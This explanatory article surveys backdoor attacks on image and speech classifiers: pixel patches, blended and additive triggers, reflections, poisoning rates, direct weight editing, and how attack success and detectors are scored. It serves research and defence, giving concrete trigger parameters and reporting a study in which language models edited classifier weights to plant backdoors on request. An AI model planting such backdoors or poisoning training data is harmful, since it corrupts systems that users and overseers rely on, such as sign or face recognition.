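# Backdoor triggers in image and speech classifiers: pixel patches, blended noise and inserted audio

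## What a backdoor trigger is and how attacks are scored

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Some papers use the term "Trojan" instead. Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that take a photograph or a recording and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn the input into a score for each label, and it returns the label with the highest score. To train the classifier, a developer collects examples with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes to reduce its errors on those examples. The developer then measures accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training.

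That last measurement covers only the kinds of input somebody thought to keep, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a backdoor can escape it. They took a system that finds traffic signs in road scenes and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To its training data they added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting model labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered pictures, a difference too small to worry a buyer. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though one photograph can't establish how often the attack works on real signs. The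 average hides a larger drop on ordinary speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

Stickers can also fool a model that has no backdoor. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that an existing model gets it wrong, and Evtimov and colleagues had already computed such stickers for stop signs. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a pattern that happens to work on a finished model, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and then makes the model respond to it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning* that the search usually takes many queries to the model, while a planted trigger is ready for use at once. The two attacks can look identical in use, especially when a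 single adversarial pattern works on many images, so the difference is whether the attacker changed the model beforehand.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor attacks from other attacks by what the attacker can control. It describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. This is a good first approximation, but both requirements have exceptions. Li and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to something already in the scene, such as a green car, so nobody has to alter the test image. An attacker who edits a model's weights needs no training data.

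### Images and recordings as arrays of numbers

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels with one brightness value per pixel, or 784 numbers in all. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the traffic-sign set GTSRB at the same size, with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, or a number from 0 to 1 after division by 255. If software computes a pixel value above the maximum, such as 300 on the 0 to 255 scale, it has to clip the value to 255.

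Sound needs only a single row of numbers, one for each moment at which the recorder samples the wave. The usual dataset for small speech classifiers is *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018), which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers, none longer than a second. Each second holds 16,000 samples, and each sample is an integer from −32,768 to 32,767, which Warden rescales to run from −1 to 1. A full one-second clip therefore has about five times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. A value of zero means black in an image and silence in a recording.

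### One formula for patches, blends and inserted sounds

Since both media are arrays, one formula can describe triggers in either. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used such a formula to generate backdoored models of many kinds. With the weight placed on the trigger, it reads:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − λ)·x + λ·t)

Here x is the original input, x' is the triggered input, and t is the pattern, an array of the same shape. The mask m is 1 where the trigger changes the input and 0 elsewhere. The mixing ratio λ runs from 0 to 1, and all multiplication is entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the second term vanishes and the input is unchanged. Where it is 1, the result is a weighted average of the original and the pattern. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100 and the pattern value is 255, λ = 1 changes the pixel to 255, while λ = 0.1 changes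 it to 90 + 25.5 = 115.5, a slightly lighter grey.

A small mask with λ = 1 gives a patch. For example, a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of an MNIST digit replaces 9 of the image's 784 pixel values. A mask of 1 everywhere with a small λ gives a blend, which moves every pixel slightly towards the pattern. In a recording, a mask over an interval gives an inserted sound. A sound lasting a tenth of a second covers 1,600 of the 16,000 samples in a one-second recording, and with λ = 1 it replaces the speech in that interval instead of playing over it.

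The meaning of α differs between papers, so its values can't be compared directly. Xu and colleagues use α for the weight of the original, so λ = 1 − α. Their blends, with α from 0.8 to 0.95, have λ from 0.05 to 0.2, and their patches have α = 0. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses α for the weight of the pattern, so λ = α. An α of 0.2 means a faint trigger in that paper, with λ = 0.2, but would mean λ = 0.8 in the notation of Xu and colleagues.

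Subtracting x from both sides gives x' − x = λ·m·(t − x), so the change depends on the input as well as the trigger. A white patch on a white background changes nothing. For this reason, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, had to use a blue square instead of a white one on photographs of house numbers, some of which already had a white corner. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they had chosen in MNIST images was always dark, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

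Triggers of this form never need clipping, because an average of two valid values is also valid. Triggers that *add* a fixed amount to the input do need clipping, and they fit the formula only loosely. One example is a less visible corner pattern in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). Some triggers cannot be described by a fixed mask and pattern at all. Wu and colleagues include attacks that warp the whole image and others that compute a different pattern for each input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not capture every kind of Trojan.

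### How the backdoor gets into the model

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with changed labels, as Gu and colleagues did. The attacker picks training examples at random, applies the trigger to copies of them, gives the copies the target label (the class the attacker wants) and adds them to the training set. Only the trigger is common to all these copies, so training links it to the target label. In the "all-to-all" variant, the attacker instead shifts each correct label by one place, so a triggered 3 is labelled 4 and a triggered 4 is labelled 5.

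The attack's weak point is that the labels are plainly wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included around 20 of the poisoned images. About 80 would remain in the data, but a reviewer would need to see far fewer than 20 images wrongly labelled "bird" to realise that somebody had tampered with it.

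Clean-label poisoning avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class. On its own, this hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, even 25% poisoning raised attack success above 50% for only one class. They offer the convincing explanation that a model can learn to classify a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They got the attack to work by first altering the images so that they were harder to classify but still looked correctly labelled. Clean-label attacks have since become more effective. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a trigger given by a fixed formula, which requires no learning or optimisation by the attacker, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks that limit the size of the trigger.

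An attacker who has the finished model can change its weights directly, without touching the training data. Hong and colleagues did this by hand on four image datasets, with attack success of at least 96% and a loss of about three points of accuracy. This took real expertise in 2021 but takes much less now. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave large language models a classifier's weights and a plain-language request, but no training data and no way to run the classifier. All five language models they tried succeeded on a small MNIST network, and the smallest edit changed six numbers. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the best edit reached 100% attack success while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. These figures describe the edited models that the language models returned, and Wang and colleagues had no complete record of how often a request fails.

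Which route is open depends on what the victim gets from outside. Li and colleagues distinguish three situations, and the attacker's powers grow from one to the next as the user's shrink:

| What the user takes from an outsider | What the attacker can change | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data only | Data, training, model, handling of inputs |
| A training service | Data and training procedure, but not the model's structure | The finished model, handling of inputs |
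| A finished model | Everything up to delivery | Handling of inputs, and the model if its files come with it |

Users often retrain part of a downloaded model for a new task, and a backdoor can still cause errors afterwards. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign model on Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively, for a model derived from a clean original. The test did not show that the attacker could still choose the model's answer.

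### Where a defender can look

Xu and colleagues sort detection methods by what the defender examines. Dataset-level detection searches a training set for poisoned examples, as in the ranking by Turner and colleagues. Model-level detection checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. Input-level detection checks whether a single input carries a trigger, usually as the input arrives.

Searching the dataset helps a user who trains on somebody else's data. It doesn't help the customer of a dishonest training service, whose own copy of the data is clean, and it can't detect a backdoor added by editing the model's weights. Checking inputs works however the attacker changed the model, but it requires extra computation on every input for as long as the model is in use. Its large advantage is that an attacked input contains the trigger, whereas a model-level detector usually has to work without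 an example of it.

Xu and colleagues consider model-level detection the most widely applicable, partly because a model that passes once needs no further checks. But if the detector misses a backdoor, the model is deployed with no other safeguard, which is a fair reason to check inputs as well.

### Scoring the attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that get the target label. (Papers shorten it to ASR, which in speech research also means automatic speech recognition.) Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, with T(x) for the triggered input and y for the true label:

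attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

The condition after the bar is easy to leave out, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without it. Under that formula, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. With two classes it would score 50%. The difference between the two formulas disappears as the true rate nears 100%, so it matters most for weak triggers, where a few percentage points are most likely to decide a comparison.

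The success rate also depends on how strong the trigger was at test time. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks* used a faint pattern in training and a more visible one in testing, and Turner and colleagues also tested their fainter triggers at full strength. A success rate measured this way is little evidence of how well the faint trigger works by itself.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it is most informative when compared with the accuracy of the same model without a backdoor. Neither clean accuracy nor attack success is enough alone. One of the language models that Wang and colleagues tested produced a CIFAR-10 network with 100% attack success, but its clean accuracy had dropped to 69.47%, and it gave the target label to 24.41% of untriggered images from other classes. Much of the network's apparent response to the trigger is a general bias towards the target label.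 Wang and colleagues report the 24.41% figure separately as the target-class false positive rate, a measure that deserves wider use.

For defences that try to repair a model, Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their original label. A repair can lower attack success without restoring the right answer, for example if a triggered stop sign is classified as a warning sign instead of a speed limit. They also define a defence effectiveness rate, which is the fall in attack success minus any fall in clean accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is only a small improvement.

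The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues test rates from 0.1% to 10%, while Xu and colleagues draw theirs from 5% to 50%. Even where these ranges overlap, the rates are not quite comparable, because Xu and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues, *add* poisoned copies to the full training set and give the number of copies as a fraction of the original set. A stated 10% is therefore 9.1% of the data the model trains on, and a stated 50% is a third.

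### Scoring the detector

A detector usually gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The detector's false positive rate is different from the target-class false positive rate, which measures a classifier's mistakes.

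Detection AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A "case" may be a training example, a model or an input, depending on the level of detection, and AUCs from different levels are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues, who use this score throughout, adapted some dataset-level and input-level methods to judge whole models, and they warn that the low results do not show that those methods perform badly at their original tasks.

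A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose a library of 1,000 models contains ten backdoored ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag nine of the backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so fewer than one in six flagged models would have a backdoor.

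## Pixel patches

The simplest trigger is a small patch. The attacker overwrites a few pixels in some training images and changes the labels of those images to the target label. Ordinary training then strengthens any rule that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the object in the picture. Handwritten sevens differ from writer to writer, but a white square in the corner has the same pixel values every time and always comes with the target label. The network can therefore classify every poisoned example as labeled just by detecting the square, a simple rule known as a shortcut. The shortcut barely affects accuracy on ordinary images, because they do not contain the square.

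The smallest trigger Gu and colleagues used was one bright pixel in the bottom-right corner of an MNIST digit. They also tried a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. With the single pixel, they trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways to misclassify one digit as another. Across these models, the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean model. The all-to-all attack is harder because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, but it failed on only 0.56% of triggered digits.

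These tests used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local arrangement of pixels, such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses. In the digit models, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign model, but three groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. To test what these units did, they multiplied the units' input weights by 20 and repeated the retraining on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell by a further 16.5 percentage points, to 45.1%, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 6.6 points, to 68.3%.

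The choice of sticker made little difference to the attack on stop signs. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of signs with a bomb sticker and 93.7% with a flower sticker, slightly more than with the yellow square. In another test, where any wrong answer counted as a success, the backdoored model's accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. A clean model scored 82.0% on signs with the same square and 90.0% without it, so the sticker itself accounts for a small part of the damage.

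### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

Later papers used patches from a single pixel to a quarter of the image, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%, which made their results hard to compare. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, therefore varied the main properties of a patch together. They used square patches with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, placed in the middle or a corner. The patches were black, white or a random green (green only on colour images), and the poisoning rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. They tested the combinations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (120,000 photographs in 200 classes), using the networks AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They repeated each combination five times, which produced about 10,000 backdoored models.

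Abad and colleagues used networks already trained on other photographs and kept most of their layers fixed, as developers often do to save computation. This choice affects almost every result. In three of the four networks, training changed only the last layer and some layers that rescale the signals. Unlike the MNIST models of Gu and colleagues, these three networks could not form new filters for the patch and had to recognise it with the ones they already had.

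Size had the largest effect. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging a black corner patch from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. For AlexNet on MNIST, the success rate stayed at around 10% with the two smaller sizes and reached as much as 80% with the largest. A clean model would also score about 10%, because Abad and colleagues count images already in the target class, so that score is no sign of a backdoor.

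The poisoning rate made little difference with an 8% patch, but with a 4% patch it could determine whether the attack worked. Higher rates also reduced clean accuracy slightly more. The total loss was usually less than one percentage point, although ResNet on TinyImageNet lost about two.

No patch position worked best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked less well in the middle than in the corners, but the difference disappeared with 8% patches. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked, while most corner patches scored close to zero. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. That could explain why middle patches do better there, but not why most corner patches fail almost completely.

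Colour mattered when it made the patch hard to tell from its surroundings. Black patches in the corners of MNIST images mostly failed because those corners are already black. For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, switching from a small black patch to a small white one raised attack success from about 10% to almost 90%. The white patch was also in a different corner, but white also did better than black in a comparison within one corner. Green did best in several of the hard cases, including the corners of TinyImageNet images, where a large green patch reached 40% attack success.

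Abad and colleagues also conclude that large networks are more vulnerable and that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch, but the evidence for both is weaker. VGG was usually the easiest network to attack and AlexNet the hardest, but the four networks tested differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The conclusion about training from scratch rests largely on AlexNet, where the attack hardly worked until they let more layers change.

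Work on other tasks also found that larger patches work better, but only up to a limit. In *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), an attack on models that locate people's limbs, success rose with patch size up to 16 × 16 pixels in a 256 × 256 image and then levelled off. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested red squares on a driving program that had learned by imitation, and found no gain beyond about 5 × 5 pixels in frames 96 pixels wide. Both limits are between 5% and 7% of the image's width. Abad and colleagues tested sizes both below and above that range, which may be why size had such a strong effect in their results. A study whose smallest patch was 10% of the image's width might have found little effect.

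The number of poisoned examples may also be a better guide to an attack's success than the poisoning rate, which is their share of the data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures and classifies an image by finding the best-matching description. They reached 50% attack success with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the lowest rate in Abad and colleagues' study. But the dataset had three million images, so 0.01% was still 300 poisoned examples. In *Invisibility Cloak*, success stopped rising at about 100 poisoned examples. These two figures come from very different tasks, so they aren't enough to show that the number matters more than the rate.

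The findings on colour and position are less consistent. *Invisibility Cloak* also found black and white patches the weakest, and attributes this to both colours being common in photographs. By contrast, *BadDet+* (2026), which tested models that locate objects as well as name them, found very similar success with blue, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares on traffic signs. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) tried the four corners, the centre and random positions, each with patches from 15 to 30 pixels wide. The attack worked in every combination, so corner patches do not fail in general.

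A patch can fail, however, if the network has learned to ignore that part of the image. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects as triggers for face recognition, and earrings worked poorly. To find out why, the researchers trained new models with the earring at different distances from the centre of the face, and the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. A map of the regions that influenced the model's answer showed that it relied mostly on facial features even when the earring was present.

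### Moving, covering and photographing a patch

All these experiments used the same patch in testing as in training. An attacker who puts a sticker on a real object can't guarantee that match. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 models with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in one corner, then moved the square in the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels reduced attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced attack success sharply, while brightening them had little effect.

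A backdoor can depend on the patch's location even though a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The later layers of many networks have separate weights for each location, so they can learn to give weight to the filter's response in one corner but not elsewhere. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, tried to remove this dependence by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image. The averaging hardly helped on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when an 8 × 8 patch stayed where it had been in training, but with averaging it succeeded at most about 33% of the time when the patch was elsewhere.

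Vision transformers can be more tolerant of a moved patch. A transformer cuts the image into square tiles and compares every tile with every other. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, trained one with a patch that replaced the central tile, then tested the patch on all 196 tiles. The attack succeeded 99.3% of the time on average, compared with around 10% over all positions for a small convolutional network. But in the paper's main comparison, which also used transformers, a plain patch in the style of Gu and colleagues worked on 98% to almost 100% of images at its training position and averaged only 1% to 15% over all positions, depending on the dataset. The architecture alone therefore does not make a patch work everywhere. The training position and the strength of the patch also matter. A fainter patch trained in the top-left tile worked well only along its own row and column.

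A network learns a patch differently if the patch moves during training. Carlini and Terzis call a patch "consistent" if it always sits in the same corner and "random" if its position varies from image to image. The network can rely on a few specific pixels to detect a consistent patch, but it has to learn the pattern of a random one wherever it appears. This probably explains why the Post-it test of Gu and colleagues worked. The signs in their training photographs appeared in many places and at many sizes, and the researchers scaled the sticker to fit each sign, so the model did not learn to associate the sticker with one fixed spot.

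Li, Zhai and colleagues found that mirroring each test image before classification cut the success of a fixed patch from 100% to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding it at random cut success to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%. When the attacker had applied similar random changes to the poisoned images during training, success stayed at 100% under both defences. Mirroring also failed against a symmetric trigger, which looks the same when mirrored. These simple defences are therefore useful against fixed patches, but a defender cannot know in advance whether the patch is fixed.

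The most detailed study of altered patches comes from face recognition. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) used a published model that recognises 2,622 people and has a backdoor set off by a square pattern. The pattern is slightly transparent, with a mixing ratio of 0.7. Unaltered, it set off the backdoor in 89% of photographs of people the model was trained to recognise and in nearly all photographs of other people. They then altered only the pattern before adding it to each photograph.

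Moving the pattern and covering part of it lowered the attack's success rate the most. Hiding the upper-left or inner part lowered it far more than hiding the same number of pixels at the outer edge or at random. Shrinking the pattern lowered it much more than enlarging it did. Stronger contrast raised the success rate, changes in sharpness had almost no effect, and saving the finished image as a JPEG typically lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. None of the changes tested that were too slight to see brought the rate below 50%. The 3 × 3 square on CIFAR-10 was much more fragile, although a shift of two or three pixels is large in an image only 32 pixels wide.

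Some of this apparent robustness does not come from the trigger. In photographs where the square would not have touched the face, the backdoored model gave the target label to 32% of the faces with no trigger present. Many of these faces were small, and the clean model recognised only 54% of them. In a second model, which estimates age, attack success never fell below 40%, even when Pasquini and Böhme covered the trigger completely. Poisoning had made both models default to the target label when their confidence was low. Tests of altered triggers therefore need a comparison run with no trigger.

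Pasquini and Böhme also printed the pattern and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed and digital versions succeeded at similar rates, though the model was generally less confident about the printed one. A frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold the pattern, and the software took the picture when the two lined up. The experiment shows that printing and filming do little harm to this trigger, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who has to place the trigger without such help. Li, Zhai and colleagues photographed a few printed CIFAR-10 images from near and far, with no such alignment, and the fixed patch failed while the patch trained with random changes worked. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

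### Do shape and pattern matter?

Papers often treat the design of the patch as unimportant, usually on weak evidence. Koffas and colleagues, for example, argue that shape and pattern are "not very important" because researchers have used many different triggers and all of them worked. But researchers seldom publish a trigger that failed.

Direct tests give the claim some support. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) attacked a model that predicts where a person will look when searching a picture. A yellow patch, a round patch, a smaller patch and a patch in another corner all gave success rates between 57% and 64%. *TrojVLM* (2024) tested black, white and red squares and three kinds of faint noise on a model that describes images, and all six worked. In the driving study, however, patches of random noise gave the attacker weaker and less predictable control than plain red ones at a low poisoning rate.

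*Sleeper Agent* (2021) concludes that the choice of patch does not affect the result, and it comes closest to testing that claim. It used a new random patch for each of 24 training runs on CIFAR-10, with an average success rate of 82%. But the standard error was 5.8 percentage points, which for 24 runs implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. The runs also used different pairs of classes, so the patches may not be the cause of this spread. Still, the average over random patches could be stable even if some patches worked much better than others.

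Differences in patch size also make it hard to compare results between papers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) notes that two well-known attacks originally used patches of 8 × 8 and 3 × 3 pixels. It found a strong correlation between patch size and success, and concludes that any comparison of attacks should hold the size constant. Otherwise, an effect of size may be mistaken for an effect of the pattern, or the reverse.

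So the claim is roughly right for a patch that is large enough, stands out from the image and looks the same in training and testing. It is wrong for a black patch on a black background, and it doesn't cover how well the backdoor survives later changes to the model. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) tested that survival on CLIP in *Perturb and Recover*. They compared patches of random noise with patches of coloured stripes one pixel wide, placing both at random positions, and then tried to remove each backdoor by training the model further on 250,000 clean images with captions. One method, CleanCLIP, distorts the images heavily during this training. Their own method, PAR, pushes the model's internal representations away from those of the poisoned model while preserving its ordinary performance. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, for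 versions of CLIP with two different image networks.

| Image network | Cleaning method | Noise patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | None | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | CleanCLIP | 14.5% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | PAR | 6.3% | 42.4% |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | None | 89.9% | 99.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | CleanCLIP | 6.4% | 86.8% |
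| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | PAR | 0.1% | 50.1% |

Before cleaning, the two patches are almost equally effective on ResNet-50, so an experiment that stopped there would have supported the common claim. After cleaning, the striped patch is far more effective on both networks. Singh and colleagues think CleanCLIP removes the noise patch because the distortions it applies resemble random noise, while stripes remain recognisable after distortion. A related test with stripes blended over the whole image fits their explanation, since CleanCLIP could remove that backdoor when stripes were added to the distortions. But the striped patch also survives PAR better, and PAR does not rely on strong distortions, so the explanation must be incomplete. The stripes also used only the most extreme colours, unlike the noise, so part of their advantage may come from contrast instead of structure.

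## Blended images and whole-image noise

A blended trigger is a second picture mixed into the whole image, whereas a patch completely changes a few pixels. The mixing ratio λ is small, so a viewer may not notice the second picture. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* introduced this attack in 2017.

Chen and colleagues tested blending on face recognition. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and trained a network called DeepID from scratch to name the person in each frame. To poison the data, they blended a pattern into face images from outside the training set and labelled them all as one randomly chosen person. The pattern was either a cartoon of Hello Kitty or random noise, with each noise value drawn once from 0 to 255 and reused for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability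 above 85%, which is stricter than requiring only that it predict the target label.

The table gives attack success rates for the noise pattern when λ was the same in training and testing.

| Poisoned images | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 3.4% | 53.7% |
| 230 | 8.7% | 74.7% |
| 577 | 28.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,154 | 44.9% | 93.2% |

These figures are much lower than the paper's headline result for noise, a success rate above 97% with 115 poisoned images. That result used λ = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in testing. The Hello Kitty trigger was also stronger in testing (λ = 0.2) than in training (λ = 0.02). Its success rate was 83.0% with 115 poisoned images and 99.9% with 577.

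At the same λ, the network seems to learn the cartoon more easily than the noise, but the cartoon is also easier for people to see. At λ = 0.2, it looks like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. The better pattern for the attacker therefore depends on whether the two are compared at equal λ or equal visibility.

The poisoned models classified ordinary faces with 95.6% to 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a clean model. Blending in a different pattern never produced the target label, so the models had not learned to react to just any overlay.

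A set of 115 poisoned images is only about 0.02% of the dataset, but that rate makes the attack look smaller than it was. Each person had about 470 images on average, so for an average target, about a fifth of the images with that person's label would be poisoned.

Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a network already trained on clean faces, by retraining only its last layer on the poisoned data. The Hello Kitty blend was harder to plant than on DeepID, needing 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7% success, compared with 230 for 95.7%. The noise blend became easier to plant, reaching 99.9% with 11 images when λ was 0.5 in testing. One possible reason is that the fixed layers mostly discard a faint cartoon but respond to strong noise in a way that no ordinary face produces, so the last layer can easily separate the noise.

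Blending also works on much larger models. Singh and colleagues backdoored CLIP with a blended noise trigger at λ = 0.2 and reached 99.4% success. In another test they blended the word "Watermarked" into the image at λ = 0.5, only at the pixels under the letters, and reached 95.6%. This trigger has a definite shape, like a patch, but the image still shows through it, as in a blend.

The main practical limit of a whole-image blend is that the attacker can't wear it or stick it on a sign, and has to alter the digital image before it reaches the classifier. Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as triggers because a person can wear them in front of a camera.

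### Blending compared with addition

Blending a pattern t into an image x with blend ratio λ changes the image by λ(t − x), so the change depends on the image. Many other whole-image triggers add the same fixed array v to every image, which gives x + v before any clipping.

The table shows the effect of both operations on the pixel at one position in four images. The blend uses λ = 0.1 and a pattern value of 200 at this position, and the additive trigger adds 16 to the pixel's value.

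| Original value | After blending | After adding |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 (+16) | 56 (+16) |
| 120 | 128 (+8) | 136 (+16) |
| 200 | 200 (no change) | 216 (+16) |
| 250 | 245 (−5) | 255 (+5, clipped from 266) |

Both triggers brighten the dark pixel by the same amount. The blend brightens a lighter pixel less, doesn't change a pixel that already matches the pattern, and darkens one that is brighter than the pattern. The additive trigger adds the same amount whatever the pixel's original brightness, until the pixel reaches its maximum value.

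Blending also fades the original image. The first two pixels in the table are 80 levels apart before blending and 72 afterwards, whereas adding the pattern keeps them 80 apart. At λ = 1 only the pattern remains, and Chen and colleagues found that their poisoned models always assigned it the target label.

The blended image (1 − λ)x + λt is the original x with every value reduced by the same proportion, plus a faint picture λt that is the same in every blended image. A network can learn to detect this constant part much as it would learn an additive trigger. The difference between blended and additive triggers matters more when measuring the size of the change, because with blending that size depends on the original image.

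### Stripes, reflections and chessboards

The best-known additive pattern is a set of faint stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added them to traffic signs using a sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j its column, m the number of columns, f the number of complete waves across the image, and Δ the largest change to any pixel. The row does not affect the value, so the stripes are vertical. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, a sign 32 pixels wide has six faint bright stripes alternating with six faint dark ones.

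For MNIST digits, Barni and colleagues instead used a ramp, which adds almost nothing to pixel brightness at the left edge and Δ at the right. Against a black background, this gradual increase is hard for a person to see but easy for a network to detect. Their tests confirmed that the ramp is hard for a network to detect in the textured photographs of signs, so they used stripes there.

Both attacks kept the correct labels, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. With Δ = 30 in training and testing and the ramp on 40% of the target digit's images, attack success ranged from 69% to 91% across the four reported target digits. With the ramp on 20% of the images, it ranged from 23% to 77%. On traffic signs, it ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes in testing. Each of these figures averages only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they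 overstate success across all classes.

Reflections have the advantage of looking natural. A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint second scene, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated this by adding a processed picture to the original. They modelled three kinds of reflection:

- When the reflected scene is in focus, they multiply the picture by a number between 0.05 and 0.4 to make it faint.
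- When it is out of focus, they blur the picture.
- When the glass is thick enough to reflect twice, they add two faint copies, 3 to 8 pixels apart.

Each reflection is a fixed whole-image pattern, but this attack uses many. Liu and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary photographs and repeatedly trained models to find the 200 that worked best as reflections. They put a randomly chosen one of these on each poisoned image without changing its label. They poisoned 20% of the target class, which was at most 3.27% of the dataset. The attack's success rate was between 75% and 92% on three sets of traffic signs, a set of faces and a 12-class part of ImageNet.

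Liu and colleagues say the attack persists through later retraining because reflections are a natural kind of feature. But they tested the models with reflections from the same 200 pictures, so the results don't show whether a network learned what reflections look like in general or only learned those 200 pictures.

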